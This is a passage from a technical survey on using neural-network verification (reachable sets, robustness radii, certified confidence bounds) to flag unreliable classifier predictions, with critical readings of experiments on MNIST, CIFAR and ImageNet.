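Suppose the output set has centre $(2.0, 1.2)$ and directions $(0.5, 0.1)$ and $(-0.2, 0.3)$. The gap at the centre is 0.8. The first direction can change it by up to $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and the second by up to $|-0.2 - 0.3| = 0.5$, so the smallest gap is $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$. It occurs at $(1.3, 1.4)$, where the second class has the higher score. The top class can change within this set, so the rule flags the prediction.

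Separate intervals for the two logits would give a looser bound on the gap between them. The first logit ranges over $[1.3, 2.7]$ and the second over $[0.8, 1.6]$, so the smallest gap would be $1.3 - 1.6 = -0.3$. The gap can't actually be this small, because the first logit is 1.3 only if the first coefficient is $-1$, and the second is 1.6 only if that coefficient is $1$.

This difference can change the conclusion. With the centre at $(2.0, 1.0)$ instead, the zonotope gives a smallest gap of $0.1$, which proves that the class can't change, while the intervals give $-0.1$, which doesn't rule out a change.

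Each score applies to one pair of classes, which is useful when some confusions matter more than others. One dataset in the paper divides breast tissue samples into six classes. Its creators considered it crucial to distinguish carcinoma from three other tissue types, but less important to distinguish those three from each other. In the experiment, the network's predictions for the three types were not stable against one another, but carcinoma was stable against every other class. A warning system could therefore ignore a small gap between two of those three types and still respond to a small gap involving carcinoma.

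### What each approximation can prove

Only a positive score from RsO proves that the class is stable, and only a negative score from RsU proves that it can change. The example's score of $-0.1$ is therefore conclusive only if it came from RsU.

If RsO gives a negative score and RsU a positive one, the result is inconclusive. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, call this uncertainty about over-approximations the "unknown dilemma". They compute many small under-approximations, choosing one side at random whenever a neuron's range crosses zero, until one violates the property or the budget runs out. They present this as the first framework to verify networks by under-approximation, although RsU had been used to prove instability more than three years earlier.

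A tighter over-approximation may still be too loose in the direction that matters for safety. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) gives an example in which the smallest ball around the outputs fails to certify a safe network, while a set chosen using the safety condition certifies it. For a classifier, looseness matters only where it affects the difference between two logits, so boxes do badly even when each logit's range is exact.

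Sampling can support a weaker claim of stability. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, run the network on $n$ random inputs from a region and record the lowest output. With confidence

$$\alpha = 1 - R^n,$$

at least a fraction $R$ of further random inputs will give an output no lower than that. If the output is the gap between two logits and all 459 sampled gaps are positive, one can be 99% confident that the class stays the same for at least 99% of the region. The inputs that change it may still sit in the remaining 1%, which matters a great deal if an attacker is choosing the input and much less if the changes are random noise.

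None of these proofs involves the true label, so if a network labels a coat as a pullover throughout the region, RsO will certify the wrong answer.

### The test against softmax confidence

Kopetzki and Günnemann tested whether the score could be used to find mistakes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes. They first compressed each image from 784 pixels to 30 numbers. Their networks for this dataset had either one hidden layer of 15 neurons or five hidden layers of 30 neurons each, and the classifier in this test was 96% accurate. Its wrong predictions mostly had scores that were negative or close to zero.

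They drew a cube around each input, letting every feature vary by up to 0.005, and computed the scores with RsO. They counted a prediction as reliable if its scores exceeded a positive threshold, so even a prediction proven stable could be flagged. They chose the threshold that most often judged reliability correctly on a validation set. The only baseline was softmax confidence.

| Score | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct verdicts overall |
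|---|---|---|---|
| RsO | 90.5% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| Softmax confidence | 92.0% | 71.4% | 90.7% |

Kopetzki and Günnemann emphasise that RsO flags more of the wrong predictions than softmax confidence does, but it also flags more of the correct ones. At these rates, among 1,000 predictions from a classifier with 96% accuracy, RsO would catch 30 of the 40 mistakes and raise 91 false alarms, while softmax confidence would catch between 28 and 29 and raise 77. A slightly stricter threshold on softmax confidence might have produced the same trade-off, and results from a single threshold per score can't rule that out. Treated as yes-or-no flags, RsO has an AUROC of 0.83 and softmax confidence 0.82.

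They call RsO's rate on wrong predictions significantly higher, but the difference may come from very few cases. If both scores were tested on the same wrong predictions, the smallest number of these that gives both percentages is 28. With 28, RsO would have caught 21 and the other score 20.

The overall figures are also less impressive than they look. The classifier was right about 96% of the time, so a rule that never flagged anything would be too. Since the threshold was meant to maximise correct verdicts, the validation set may have contained a larger share of mistakes, or the threshold may have transferred poorly.

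The experiment shows that a score from a reachable set can find most of a small network's mistakes, about as well as a baseline that needs no extra computation. Unlike the baseline, RsO also provides the certificate. RsO's running time grows with the number of features, the number of neurons and the size of the input set, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on large image classifiers.

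### Regression models

A regression model has no predicted class that could change, so Kopetzki and Günnemann measure the extent of the reachable set in each output, from its lowest to its highest value. After putting inputs and outputs on a common scale, they call a model robust if no output's extent exceeds that of the input set, which means the model does not magnify small changes to the input.

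The paper uses this measure to compare and train models, but does not test whether predictions with wider sets have larger errors. Its training method adds a penalty whenever an output set is wider than the input set. The penalty made the sets smaller but raised the test error from 0.20 to 0.24 on a dataset about abalone and from 0.12 to 0.18 on one about airfoils. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as not significant, but increases of 20% and 50% are substantial.

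The criterion also penalises accurate models of steep functions. If the true output rises three times as fast as the input, an accurate model's output set is three times as wide as its input set. Using the extent of the output set to flag individual predictions would require comparing it with real errors, for instance through the error correlation described in the previous section.

### How the input set changes the verdict

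Someone has to choose the region around the input, and the score depends on that choice. The dependence is easy to write down when no ReLU changes sign within the region, because the network is then affine there. Let $w_j$ be the rate at which the gap $z_a - z_b$ changes with feature $j$. For a cube in which every feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$, the score becomes

$$s_b = z_a - z_b - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

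Kopetzki and Günnemann use two other shapes besides the cube. Their "box" allows larger changes to some features than to others, based on how the data vary, and has the same volume as the cube. Their "free" shape allows all features to move up or down together by at most $\varepsilon$, and each to vary slightly on its own. On an ordinary image, this corresponds to brightening or darkening the whole picture.

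The shape of the input set alone can decide whether a prediction is flagged. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and depends on two features with rates $3$ and $-3$. A cube with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower the gap by 0.6, to $-0.1$. If the two features must move together, their effects cancel, and letting each also vary separately by 0.01 lowers the gap by at most 0.06, to 0.44. Both results are correct because the two sets describe different kinds of disturbance.

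The sets also ignore how likely each disturbance is. The worst point of a cube is a corner, where every feature moves as far as it can in its most harmful direction. With 30 independent features of equal influence, uniform random noise in the cube typically changes the gap by only a tenth of that worst case. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) makes a related point about the distance to the nearest class boundary. An input may be far from the boundary but surrounded by it, so that many unlikely changes together pose a considerable risk. Another input may be vulnerable in only a narrow range of directions, but real disturbances in those directions can be common.

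Size matters even if the shape is right. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary gap between the logits, which carries much the same information as softmax confidence. That may be part of the reason why the two scores performed so similarly at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, nearly every prediction gets a negative score. Between these extremes, the ranking itself can change. Compare a prediction with a gap of 1.0 and total rate $\sum_j |w_j| = 40$ with another that has a gap of 0.9 and a total rate of 10:

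| $\varepsilon$ | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A perturbation size that works for one network may not suit another, especially if they were trained differently. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated how far inputs had to move before the predicted class changed. For an image classifier with ordinary training, the median distance was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs, raised these medians to 0.0033 and 0.00049. Flagging any prediction whose class changes within 0.0003 would catch more than half of the first network's mistakes but fewer than half of the second's. The second network was more stable, but its mistakes were no easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.829 for the first.

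Training methods that make reachable sets smaller do not necessarily make them better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) passes zonotopes through the network during training and uses gradients that pull all the outputs towards the centre of their set. This makes networks more robust and easier to verify, but it can shrink the sets of right and wrong predictions alike. Kopetzki and Günnemann's own training loss for classifiers penalises negative scores only on correctly classified examples, which might help with separation, but they evaluated it for robustness and accuracy, not for finding mistakes.

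Instead of fixing the region's size in advance, one can grow the region until the score reaches zero. In the example above, that happens at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ for the first prediction and 0.09 for the second, if the network stays affine over regions that large. *Robustness quantification* (2025) applies the same idea to a classifier's probability distribution over features and classes, and scores each prediction by the smallest change to that distribution that could alter the predicted class.

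## Distance to a changed prediction as a trust score

Growing the region around an input until the prediction could change turns the size of the region into the score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, call this size the robustness radius. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, it is

$$R(f, x) = \max\{\eta : f(y) = f(x) \text{ for every } y \text{ with } \|y - x\| \le \eta\}.$$

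The distance $\|y - x\|$ is the largest change to any one pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.01 means that all the pixels can shift by up to 0.01 at once, in any combination, without changing the predicted class.

If the network is affine near the input, the radius has a simple form. Let $a$ be the predicted class, and let $w_{b,j}$ be the rate at which the gap between its logit and that of class $b$ changes with pixel $j$. Then

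$$R = \min_{b \neq a} \frac{z_a - z_b}{\sum_j |w_{b,j}|}.$$

In the previous section's last example, the prediction with the larger gap (1.0 against 0.9) had the smaller radius (0.025 against 0.09) because its gap was four times as sensitive to the input. The radius is the gap divided by this sensitivity. Softmax confidence already reflects the gap, so the radius can be a better warning than confidence only if the sensitivity is related to mistakes.

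### Searching for the radius

Most verifiers check whether the class stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a given $\eta$, but they don't compute a radius. Liu and colleagues find the radius by binary search. They start with a range from 0 to some large value and check the midpoint. If the verifier proves that the class is stable there, they keep the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half.

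Suppose the range runs from 0 to 0.256 and the true radius is 0.09. The check fails at 0.128, succeeds at 0.064, fails at 0.096 and succeeds at 0.080, so the radius lies between 0.080 and 0.096. Eight halvings narrow the range to a width of 0.001.

The search returns the lower end of the final range, which is a proven lower bound on the true radius. With a complete verifier, this bound can be as close to the true radius as the user wants. If the verifier is incomplete, the search treats every "unknown" as a failure, so the bound can be far below the true radius. A warning system that only tests whether the radius exceeds a threshold can skip the search and run the verifier once at that threshold.

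*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a lower bound with less computation. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast its outputs can change as the input moves. If designers build a network with a known $L$, the gap between the top two logits divided by $L\sqrt{2}$ is a proven lower bound on the radius in Euclidean distance, and it takes no more computation than the prediction itself. Because $L$ is the same for every input, the bound adds a guarantee but ranks predictions exactly as the logit gap does, so it can't flag a mistake that the logit gap misses.

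### An early test on real mistakes

Liu and colleagues first trained a very small MNIST network, with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and an accuracy of 95.82%. They computed radii for 100 images in each of six categories. Two categories contained unaltered test images, one for those the network classified correctly and one for those it misclassified. The other four contained adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network fail. Two of these four came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one with steps of 0.1 and the other with steps of 0.05. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. The last two came from the Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the network fail.

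Correctly classified images had much larger radii than any of the other five categories. Adversarial examples from the last two attacks had the smallest radii. This follows almost directly from how the attacks work, because an attack that stops as soon as the class changes leaves the image just across the boundary. Ordinary mistakes are not placed near a boundary in this way, so high detection rates on these attacks are little evidence that the radius can also detect ordinary mistakes.

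Complete verification took 11 seconds per check on a desktop processor, even though the network had only 100 neurons. Computing one radius takes eight or nine checks, so it took about a minute and a half. An incomplete verifier based on zonotopes took about a quarter of a second per check. It returned zero for a few radii, and the rest were between 44% and 100% of the exact values. Correct predictions still had clearly larger radii than wrong ones.

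Verifiers have improved much since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It combines the optimised line bounds of α-CROWN with a search that splits the problem into cases, and runs both on a graphics card. It was entered in every benchmark, including those with networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 100 and 200 classes) and the large image classifier VGG16. An 11-second check on 100 neurons therefore doesn't show what complete verifiers can do now, although the competition's rules still allow minutes per query.

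A proven radius also depends on the computer's arithmetic. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found in *Getting A-Round Guarantees* that rounding errors can make the computed radius larger than the true one.

Liu and colleagues could not compute exact radii for a larger convolutional MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, even after several days, so they used only the incomplete verifier. Rejecting every image with an approximate radius below 0.01 removed 75% of the mistakes and 3% of the correct predictions. It also removed 95% of the adversarial examples from FGSM with a step size of 0.1, and all of those from the other three attacks.

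They repeated the test on 100 randomly chosen images per category and got very similar results. The same threshold rejected 80% of mistakes and 4% of correct predictions. The repeat is weaker confirmation for mistakes than it seems, because the network misclassified only 138 of the 10,000 test images, and at least 62 of those must appear in both samples.

Joining Liu and colleagues' results at different thresholds with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97 for telling mistakes from correct predictions. They did not compute softmax confidence for the same images, so their experiment can't show whether the radius is any better than that baseline, which needs no extra computation.

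The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where the network's accuracy was only 73.66%. Over ten images per group, the average radius was 0.0017 for correct predictions and 0.0009 for wrong ones, a ratio of about two, compared with almost three for the MNIST network. Adversarial examples from FGSM had almost the same radii as correct predictions, and in two other CIFAR-10 networks, those made with steps of 0.1 had a slightly larger average radius than correct predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the low accuracy. In all 34 networks they trained, the average radius was larger for correct predictions than for mistakes, though again with only ten images in each group.

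### How many flags are right

A threshold of 0.01 rejects 75% of mistakes and 3% of correct predictions, but most of the predictions it rejects are correct, because correct predictions are far more common. At 98.62% accuracy, 10,000 inputs produce 138 mistakes and 9,862 correct predictions. The threshold rejects about 104 of the mistakes and 296 of the correct predictions, so roughly one in four rejected predictions is a mistake.

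The same calculation for other thresholds shows how quickly the share falls. The rejection rates are for the first 100 images in each category.

| Threshold | Mistakes rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Mistakes caught in 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 66% | 2% | 91 | 197 | 32% |
| 0.010 | 75% | 3% | 104 | 296 | 26% |
| 0.012 | 89% | 8% | 123 | 789 | 13% |
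| 0.014 | 97% | 13% | 134 | 1,282 | 9% |
| 0.016 | 100% | 24% | 138 | 2,367 | 6% |

At a threshold of 0.006, the rule rejected 49 of the 100 mistakes and none of the 100 correct predictions. It could still raise false alarms on other inputs. If it wrongly rejected 1% of correct predictions, a sample of 100 would contain no false alarms more than a third of the time, but 10,000 inputs would produce about 99 of them, compared with 68 mistakes caught.

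Any other flag with the same two rejection rates would do equally well, and on a less accurate model a much larger share of its flags would be right. A model with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 inputs, so the flag would catch 750 of them and raise 270 false alarms, and almost three in four flags would be right. Whether the one in four from the MNIST example is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check a flag. In that example, staff would review 4% of the inputs, and the error rate would fall from 1.38% overall to 0.36% among the rest.

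### Estimating the radius with attacks

Yan and Weng estimate the radius without a verifier, by attacking the input and recording how far they had to move it. A successful attack shows that some input at that distance gets a different class, so the distance is an upper bound on the true radius, whereas a verifier gives a lower bound. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also describes the distance to the closest adversarial example as an upper bound.

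A flag's meaning depends on whether the distance came from a verifier or an attack. If a verifier can prove stability only up to 0.003, the prediction may be fragile or the verifier's bounds may be loose. If an attack changes the class at 0.003, the prediction is certainly fragile, and the altered image proves it. But an attack can't guarantee that an unflagged prediction is stable, because a better attack might have succeeded at a smaller distance.

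RR-BS, the first of Yan and Weng's two estimates, combines FGSM with a binary search. Ordinary FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, but they use the predicted class instead. They compute the gradient once to fix a direction for each pixel, then move the image in that direction, doubling the distance until the predicted class changes. They then repeatedly halve the remaining range to find where it changes. Each image takes one gradient computation and 25 runs of the network.

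RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line estimate. Let $h_i(t)$ be the logit of class $i$ after moving a distance $t$ in the chosen direction. One extra run of the network at $t = 0.01$ gives an approximate slope $h_i'$ for every class. Class $i$ then overtakes the predicted class $a$ at

$$t_i = \frac{h_a(0) - h_i(0)}{h_i' - h_a'},$$

if this is positive, and the estimate is the smallest such $t_i$. Suppose the logits are 3, 2 and 1, and a step of 0.01 changes them to 2.8, 2.1 and 1.5. The slopes are −20, 10 and 50. The second class would catch up after 1/30 = 0.033 and the third after 2/70 = 0.029, so the estimate is 0.029, and the class with the lowest logit sets it.

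RR-Fast doesn't check that the class changes at the distance it estimates, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. On CIFAR-10, it processed 825 images per second, nearly as many as softmax confidence (952) and far more than RR-BS (60) or FAB (18), an attack designed to measure the distance accurately. The AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.957 for RR-Fast, 0.959 for RR-BS and 0.963 for FAB, so FAB's greater accuracy in measuring distance made little difference to the ranking.

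Liu and colleagues also tried CLEVER, which estimates the radius without proving it. Its estimates were much further from the exact radii than the incomplete verifier's, and they separated correct predictions from the other categories less clearly.

### Training the radii apart

Training can also make a network's radii more informative, but adversarial training did not do so in the experiment described in the previous section. This method replaces each training image with the worst version that an attack finds within a distance $\varepsilon$, which moves the class boundaries away from the training images. The radii of right and wrong predictions alike became roughly three to four times as large, and detection did not improve. AUROC depends only on the order of the radii, so multiplying every radius by three would make the network more stable without changing AUROC.

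Yan and Weng also tried the reverse. They replaced each training image with the lowest-loss version within the same distance, so an image close to the correct region added little to the loss. The radii of both groups shrank to less than a third of their original size, and detection again did not improve.

Their method, Radius Aware Training (RAT), uses each objective where it helps. For a training image $x$ with label $y$ and loss $\ell$, the added term is

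$$L_{\text{RAT}} = \begin{cases} \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x', y) & \text{if the network classifies } x \text{ correctly,} \\ \min_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x', y) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The first line pushes boundaries away from images that the network gets right. The second tolerates mistakes that a tiny change would fix, so wrong predictions should stay close to a boundary. The paper sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, uses FGSM to find both altered images, and adds the term to the ordinary loss.

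The table compares the radius from RR-BS with softmax confidence on the same RAT-trained networks, so any difference comes from the score alone.

| Dataset and network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, softmax | FPR95, radius | FPR95, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.9585 | 0.9373 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.8928 | 0.8935 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
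| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

The radius does better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The two scores are nearly equal on CIFAR-100, and softmax confidence does better on both measures on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The number of classes may explain this pattern, but the networks, image sizes and training schedules also differ. The largest gap in the table, 20 points of FPR95, is also the least certain, because the softmax figure had a standard deviation of 19.6 points over three runs.

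On ImageNet, RAT's benefit came from the training rather than the radius. The AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.8644 with standard training to 0.8679 after RAT.

A second comparison, on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, also casts doubt on the explanation for why adversarial training fails to help. Adversarial training raised the AUROC of the radius from 0.926 to 0.955, the reversed version raised it to 0.950, and RAT raised it to 0.959. Two objectives that should move the radii in opposite directions both helped, so much of the gain probably comes from something they share, perhaps training on slightly altered images. The difference between RAT and plain adversarial training is smaller than the variation between runs.

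### A stable prediction can be wrong

The main objection to all these scores is that a stable prediction can be wrong, as with the coat that a network labels as a pullover throughout a region. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the time of prediction, which would make the model unnecessary.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) classified small retinal scans into four categories, one healthy and three with signs of disease. They measured stability by applying six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, blur and JPEG compression. One network kept its prediction in 91% of these trials but was right on only 63% of the images. It recognised 12% of the scans showing drusen, small deposits under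 the retina, and its wrong answers on these scans were as stable as its other predictions.

Part of the cause was that drusen made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images, so the networks had learned to choose that class rarely. Adjusting the outputs for this difference raised the average share of drusen images that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. Such a bias shifts the boundary for a whole class, so misclassified images can lie far from it and have large radii.

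A large radius can itself be a fault. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images if pixels changed by up to 0.4. Altering digits by hand within that limit changed the label people gave them in 88% of cases. The classifier agreed with human labels on only 60% of images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The region covered by the proof was so large that it contained other digits. This is a danger for networks with very large radii, but not for thresholds as small as 0.01. A large radius also doesn't show that a prediction is reliable far from the training data, where a network may assign the same class to a vast region in which no label makes sense.

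The radius can be a useful warning even if some mistakes are stable, as long as mistakes tend to have smaller radii than correct predictions. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show that they do. The radius may also catch mistakes that confidence scores miss. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that networks are more likely to be overconfident about inputs that are easy to attack. When Yan and Weng kept only high-confidence predictions, they found that every score became worse at detecting mistakes, but the radius worsened least.

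### What stability adds to the logit gap

The statistical reply shows that the radius is informative, but softmax confidence is informative too. The more demanding test is whether stability helps once the logits are known. Kalita and Singh start from an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits and $\Delta$ the vector by which a change to the image moves the logits. If the class changes, then

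$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The gap closes fastest when the top logit falls and a rival rises by the same amount $d$. The gap then shrinks by $2d$ while the logit vector moves a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,d$, and the ratio of the two gives the factor.

A changed prediction therefore depends on the gap, which the ordinary output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Stability can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same gap. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by gap and compared right and wrong predictions within each group. The distance moved had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Over a wider range of networks and datasets, a stability score based on whether predictions stayed the same and how much confidence changed was worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes in every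 family of models. In one family, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Yan and Weng, where the radius beat softmax confidence by 0.02 on one network, but the perturbations differ. Blur and brightness move an image in directions unrelated to the nearest boundary, while an attack moves it in a direction that quickly reduces the predicted class's lead over other classes. Sensitivity in the worst direction may be related to mistakes even if average sensitivity is not. The ImageNet result suggests that any such relation is unreliable.

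Ngnawé and colleagues used the FAB attack to estimate radii for 10,000 test images on many CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks trained to resist attacks. In all but two of the networks, the logit gap ranked images in much the same order as the radius, with a correlation of up to 0.86. They use the gap to spot fragile predictions without running an attack. In networks where the two rankings are almost identical, the radius can't find many mistakes that the logit gap misses, even though it takes more compute.

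Stability helps most when something has distorted the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the networks that Kalita and Singh tested had an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy, and the stability score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Blurring was the most useful change because it removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. The difference was larger for adversarial examples. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, stability separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.37 because the attack had made the networks confident in the wrong class.

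Both advantages have limits. When Kalita and Singh combined stability with confidence in one score and fitted it on clean images, adding stability improved detection on noisy images by only 0.009. They needed labelled images with similar noise for a substantial gain. An attacker who knew about the stability check could also defeat it. Under such attacks at 4/255, the check's AUROC fell to 0.09, although only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction.

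*Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) defines an uncertainty score as an estimate of how much doubt there is about a prediction, and a robustness score as an estimate of how much doubt the prediction could withstand, regardless of how much there is. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, find that using both can assess reliability better than using either alone. Their robustness score varies the model's probability distribution and leaves the input fixed, so the result is encouraging for combining the radius with an uncertainty score but does not directly apply to it.

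### Radii after retraining

A threshold on the radius is specific to one network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then gave α,β-CROWN up to five minutes to prove that each of 100 test images would keep its class.

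Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the ten networks. The verifier proved that pixel changes of up to 0.007 would not change the prediction for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A rule that flags every image without a proof would flag 46 of the 100 images on an average network, about 17 on a network one standard deviation more robust, and about 75 on a network one standard deviation less robust. On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

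Part of this spread probably comes from the choice of threshold. Averaged over the ten MNIST networks, the share of images with a proof dropped from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Many radii must lie in that narrow band, so a network whose radii are all slightly larger than another's will have far more of them above 0.007. This difference in scale would not change how well the radius ranks mistakes within one network. Le and Cao measured only the share of images with a proof, on one small architecture, so their results don't show whether the ranking also varies between seeds.

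Choosing a random seed by how well its network does on a sample of images is unreliable. Across networks, the correlation between performance on the first 50 images and on the other 50 was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on the Mars photographs. Anyone who retrains a network, even on the same data and to the same accuracy, should therefore set the threshold again.

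## Proven limits on confidence for out-of-distribution inputs

A large radius can also mean that an input is far from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that ReLU networks become more confident there, not less. For almost any input $x$, if all its values are multiplied by a number $t$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as $t$ grows.

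### Why confidence and radius both grow

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions and is affine within each. The inputs $tx$ lie on a straight ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so the ray visits each region at most once and must end in one that extends to infinity. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is

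$$z_k(tx) = t\,(v_k \cdot x) + c_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $c_k$ are fixed. The class $a$ with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually wins, and its lead over any other class grows in proportion to $t$, so the softmax confidence tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$, which would hardly ever happen in a trained network.

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, can't fix this because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. The problem is specific to the architecture, since Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, give all classes almost equal probabilities when the input is far from the data.

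The same geometry determines the robustness radius. The boundaries of a region are the places where the value entering some hidden neuron changes sign. In the last region, that value for neuron $i$ is $t\,(u_i \cdot x) + d_i$, so the distance to the neuron's boundary, measured by the largest change to any one feature, is

$$D_i(t) = \frac{|t\,(u_i \cdot x) + d_i|}{\sum_j |u_{ij}|}.$$

Unless the ray happens to run parallel to a boundary, every $D_i$ grows in proportion to $t$. The predicted class can change only if the input leaves the region or the lead shrinks to zero inside it, so

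$$R(tx) \ge \min\left( \min_i D_i(t),\; \min_{b \ne a} \frac{t\,(v_a - v_b)\cdot x + c_a - c_b}{\sum_j |v_{aj} - v_{bj}|} \right).$$

Both terms grow in proportion to $t$, so the radius grows at least as fast. Suppose there are two classes, the lead is $2t - 1$, its total rate of change is 10, and the nearest boundary is $0.2t$ away. At $t = 1$ the radius is 0.1 and the confidence is 0.73. At $t = 10$ the radius is 1.9 and the confidence is within $10^{-8}$ of 1, so neither a check for small radii nor a check for low confidence would flag the input.

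Bounding the outputs over a fixed-size region around the input doesn't help either, even with a method as loose as IBP. For a cube of fixed size, the network's weights limit how wide IBP's output bounds can be, wherever the cube is. The predicted class's lead over the other classes grows without limit as the input moves farther out, so IBP will eventually prove the prediction stable.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, as some sensor readings can. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so it doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains for images by scaling up random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipping the pixels back to the valid range. They compared ordinary training with ACET, a method that searches around noise images for the point of highest confidence and trains the network to be less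 confident there. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Training data | Median scale factor, ordinary | Median scale factor, ACET | Above 95% confidence after clipping, ordinary | Above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

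The ordinary networks still gave confident answers for almost all the clipped noise images. ACET helped a lot within the valid range but could not stop confidence from growing outside it.

Stability is also an unreliable sign of familiarity for less extreme images. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) added random noise to each image 25 times and measured how much an OOD score varied. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this instability had an average AUROC of 0.705 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.837 for the median of the same 25 scores. Instability did worst on images of textures, at 0.611. Stoica et al. suggest that some images very unlike the training data produce stable scores because the network is insensitive to them.

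### An upper bound on confidence

A stable prediction may be confidently wrong on an OOD input, so it is more useful to prove that confidence stays low. Ordinary training methods can lower confidence on unmodified OOD images. Outlier exposure, for example, trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of unrelated images. The confidence of a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.924. When an attack could change each pixel of the CIFAR-100 images by up to 0.01 to raise the confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.110.

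These figures come from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which proposed a method called GOOD to limit such attacks. GOOD uses IBP to compute an upper limit on the network's confidence on any input in a cube around an OOD image, and trains the network to make this limit small.

The first step is to bound the difference between each pair of logits. Let $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ be the IBP limits on the last hidden layer, and $W_k$ and $b_k$ the weights and offset that produce logit $k$. Then $z_k - z_l$ is at most

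$$u_{kl} = (W_k - W_l)^+ \cdot \overline h + (W_k - W_l)^- \cdot \underline h + b_k - b_l,$$

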